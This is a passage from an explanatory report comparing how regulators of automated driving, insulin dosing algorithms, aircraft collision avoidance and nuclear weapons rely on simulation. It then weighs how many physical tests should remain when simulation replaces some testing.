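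Larger trials followed before such a product reached the market. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) studied 168 patients, 112 of whom used the automated system. None had a severe episode of low glucose. By the 3/n rule, the chance of one could still be as high as about 2.7% per patient over six months, so even the human trial left rare failures to be detected by monitoring after approval.

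The simulator the FDA accepted in 2008 was weak at modeling low glucose, where errors are most dangerous. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man et al., 2014) describes a 2013 version with a better model of low glucose and of glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. Accepting the earlier version was defensible because the next stage was a short hospital trial with doctors present. It would have been much less defensible if patients had taken the algorithm straight home.

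### Simulated air traffic

The collision-warning system ACAS X was tested in millions of simulated encounters between aircraft. Real near collisions are too rare to provide enough test cases, so Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues built a statistical model from US radar recordings (*Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*, 2010). The model describes how altitude, speed, turns and climbs occur together in real traffic, and it can generate new encounters with the same patterns.

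The international standard for aircraft collision avoidance systems limits the ratio of expected collisions with the system to expected collisions without it. The ratio may be at most 0.18 if the other aircraft has no such system, and at most 0.04 if both aircraft have one and both pilots respond.

The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is less sensitive than a failure rate to some simulator errors. If the simulator generates twice as many dangerous encounters as real traffic contains, both counts double and the ratio stays the same. A missing type of encounter can still distort the ratio. Suppose a million simulated encounters lead to 1,000 collisions without the system and 180 with it, a ratio of 0.18 that exactly meets the standard. If real traffic also contains a type of encounter that adds 100 collisions, and the system prevents none of them, the true ratio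 is 280/1,100, or about 0.25, and the system misses the standard.

The Federal Aviation Administration also flew prototypes in planned encounters between test aircraft. Such flights are too few to measure a collision rate, but they show whether the sensors, software and displays work together on real aircraft.

Experience with the predecessor, TCAS, shows why monitoring matters as well. Its instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" told pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found through monitoring that some pilots did the opposite. A simulator can't reveal this problem if its simulated pilots always understand the instruction. The next version of the system replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off".

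### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

American weapons laboratories compare a margin with its uncertainty, a method they call quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). A modern nuclear weapon has two stages, and the first explosion must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin $M$ is the difference between the energy the first stage should release and the minimum that the second needs. The uncertainty $U$ covers both figures. The laboratories want

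$$\frac{M}{U} > 1,$$

and preferably well above 1.

In an invented example, the first stage should release 10 units of energy, give or take 1.2, and the second stage needs 7, give or take 0.9. The margin is 3. If the laboratory adds the two uncertainties, $U$ is 2.1 and the ratio of the margin to $U$ is 1.4. If it treats them as independent and takes the square root of the sum of their squares, $U$ is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.

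A ratio of 2 does not correspond to a particular failure probability. If the errors follow a normal distribution and $U$ is two standard deviations, the weapon fails about 32 times in a million. If $U$ is one standard deviation, it fails about 23,000 times in a million. Anyone who wants to use such a ratio for a car first has to establish how the errors are distributed and how many standard deviations $U$ represents. With braking of 4 m/s², known to within 0.1, the following car has a ratio of about 2.6, but that ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of 0.1.

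Simulations of nuclear weapons depend heavily on records of past tests. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests up to 1992, some of them jointly with Britain. Weapons scientists check and adjust their programs against those records, then use the programs to judge how ageing or a replaced part affects a weapon. They also take weapons apart to inspect them and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The old records help less the further a design departs from those already tested, so the government says its planned W93 warhead will draw on designs it has already tested.

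The National Academies reviewed the method in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying the Reliability of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2009) and considered the framework sound and valuable. But the laboratories applied it differently, and the reviewers wanted better methods for identifying uncertainties and combining them into one figure, as well as clearer documentation, including a record of where the laboratories had relied on expert judgement. Experts with a rich archive of full-scale results were still debating how to calculate $U$ nearly two decades after the last test, so it is not surprising that the UN talks have not settled the question for cars.

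### Fixed systems and changing ones

The cases differ in what simulation replaced and in what remained:

| Case | What simulation replaced | Real evidence that remained | Why assessors trusted the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, UN | Some track and road tests | Track and road tests, monitoring | Credibility assessment |
| Automated driving, EU | Tests beyond the required list | Listed track and road tests, yearly reports | Credibility assessment, with physical checks possible |
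| Automatic braking, UN proposal | Up to 70% of required tests | At least one test per scenario variant | Validation under an annex to the regulation |
| Insulin dosing | Animal trials | Human trials | Measurements of human metabolism |
| ACAS X | Counting collisions in real traffic | Radar recordings, flight tests, monitoring | Encounters modelled on recorded traffic |
| Nuclear weapons | New nuclear explosions | Past tests, partial experiments, inspections | Agreement with past tests |

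Reactor licensing fits the same pattern, since operators have to compare their realistic simulations with experiments.

In medicine and aviation, developers tried the system in a controlled real setting before the public depended on it. A learned driving system can also go through track tests and a staged release, but the evidence applies only to the version that went through them. If a developer releases an update every month and each update passes 100 track tests without a failure, the developer can claim only that each one fails in fewer than 3% of such tests.

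Another advantage of the older simulators is that much of what they model doesn't depend on the product under test. A dose of insulin has the same effect whichever algorithm set it, so researchers can use the same virtual patients to test the next algorithm. Developers can reuse models of tyres and brakes in the same way, but they have to check simulated camera images again for each new network.

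Strong evidence is possible even for learned systems. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved safety properties of neural networks that imitated an early version of ACAS X for drones. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. An insulin algorithm also works mainly from a short series of glucose readings. Engineers can explore such inputs fairly thoroughly. A driving network that receives millions of pixels has far more ways to fail, and no similar proof is available for it.

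The older systems also change slowly. Standards bodies published the TCAS version with the corrected instruction in 2008, and European rules gave airlines until December 2015 to install it on existing aircraft. Weapons laboratories avoid changing a tested design where they can. Learned driving software may change many times a year, and retraining a network to handle one situation can change how it behaves in others.

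A developer can reduce the repeated work by running the old and new versions through the same simulated situations. If they behave differently in 2,000 of 3 million runs, the developer can concentrate its track tests on those 2,000. This is sensible, but the comparison misses any change that appears only with real images or real people. The EU regulation defines an identification number for the approved software, so an authority can check which version its approval covers, but it can't use the number to judge whether a later change is harmless.

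Language-model agents lack nearly all of these advantages. Other language models often simulate their users and tools in tests, no physical law limits those models' errors, and developers replace the agents frequently. A regulator following the insulin example would have nothing comparable to the measurements of human metabolism.

### How many physical tests to keep

Industry wants regulators to accept more virtual tests. Foretellix argues that physical tests are slow and costly and can't reproduce enough of the situations a vehicle will meet. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage. Foretellix reports that the 30% minimum for automatic braking is expected to fall as simulation improves. Wayve, which develops learned driving software, told Highways News that simulation is central to any credible safety case. It wants a single international standard so that countries can trust the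 same evidence.

These are good reasons to add simulated tests but less convincing reasons to drop physical ones, since skipping a braking test on a dry track does not make a simulated pedestrian in fog more accurate. Cost is a more relevant argument, but the saving is uncertain. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Use of virtual testing in the assessment of AEBS*, which covers the 2023 debate on automatic braking, Japan's expert warned that validating a simulator could take more physical tests than the existing rules required.

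Suppose the rules require 20 physical tests and allow 14 of them to be virtual, but validating the simulator takes 60 real stops. For the first car model, the manufacturer runs 46 more real tests than it would have without the simulator. By the fifth model, it has saved more tests than the validation took, provided that the validation carries over from one model to the next. Simulation reaches that point much sooner for an automated driving system that needs thousands of test situations.

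Regulators also have their own reasons to keep physical tests. The manufacturer builds the simulator, picks the accuracy threshold and reports the results, whereas an official can watch a car stop on a track. Under the EU regulation, the authority also chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature to test. If the manufacturer doesn't know them in advance, it can't adjust its simulator to match those tests. Authorities that haven't agreed on what qualifications their assessors need are also poorly placed to judge a simulator from its documentation.

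Requiring a fixed share of physical tests is a crude safeguard, though. The physical thirty percent could all take place on dry asphalt, where the simulator is probably most accurate. For the following car, ten real stops on ice would be more useful than a hundred on a dry road. The rule of at least one test per scenario variant partly prevents this problem, but only if the variants include the conditions in which the simulator is most uncertain.
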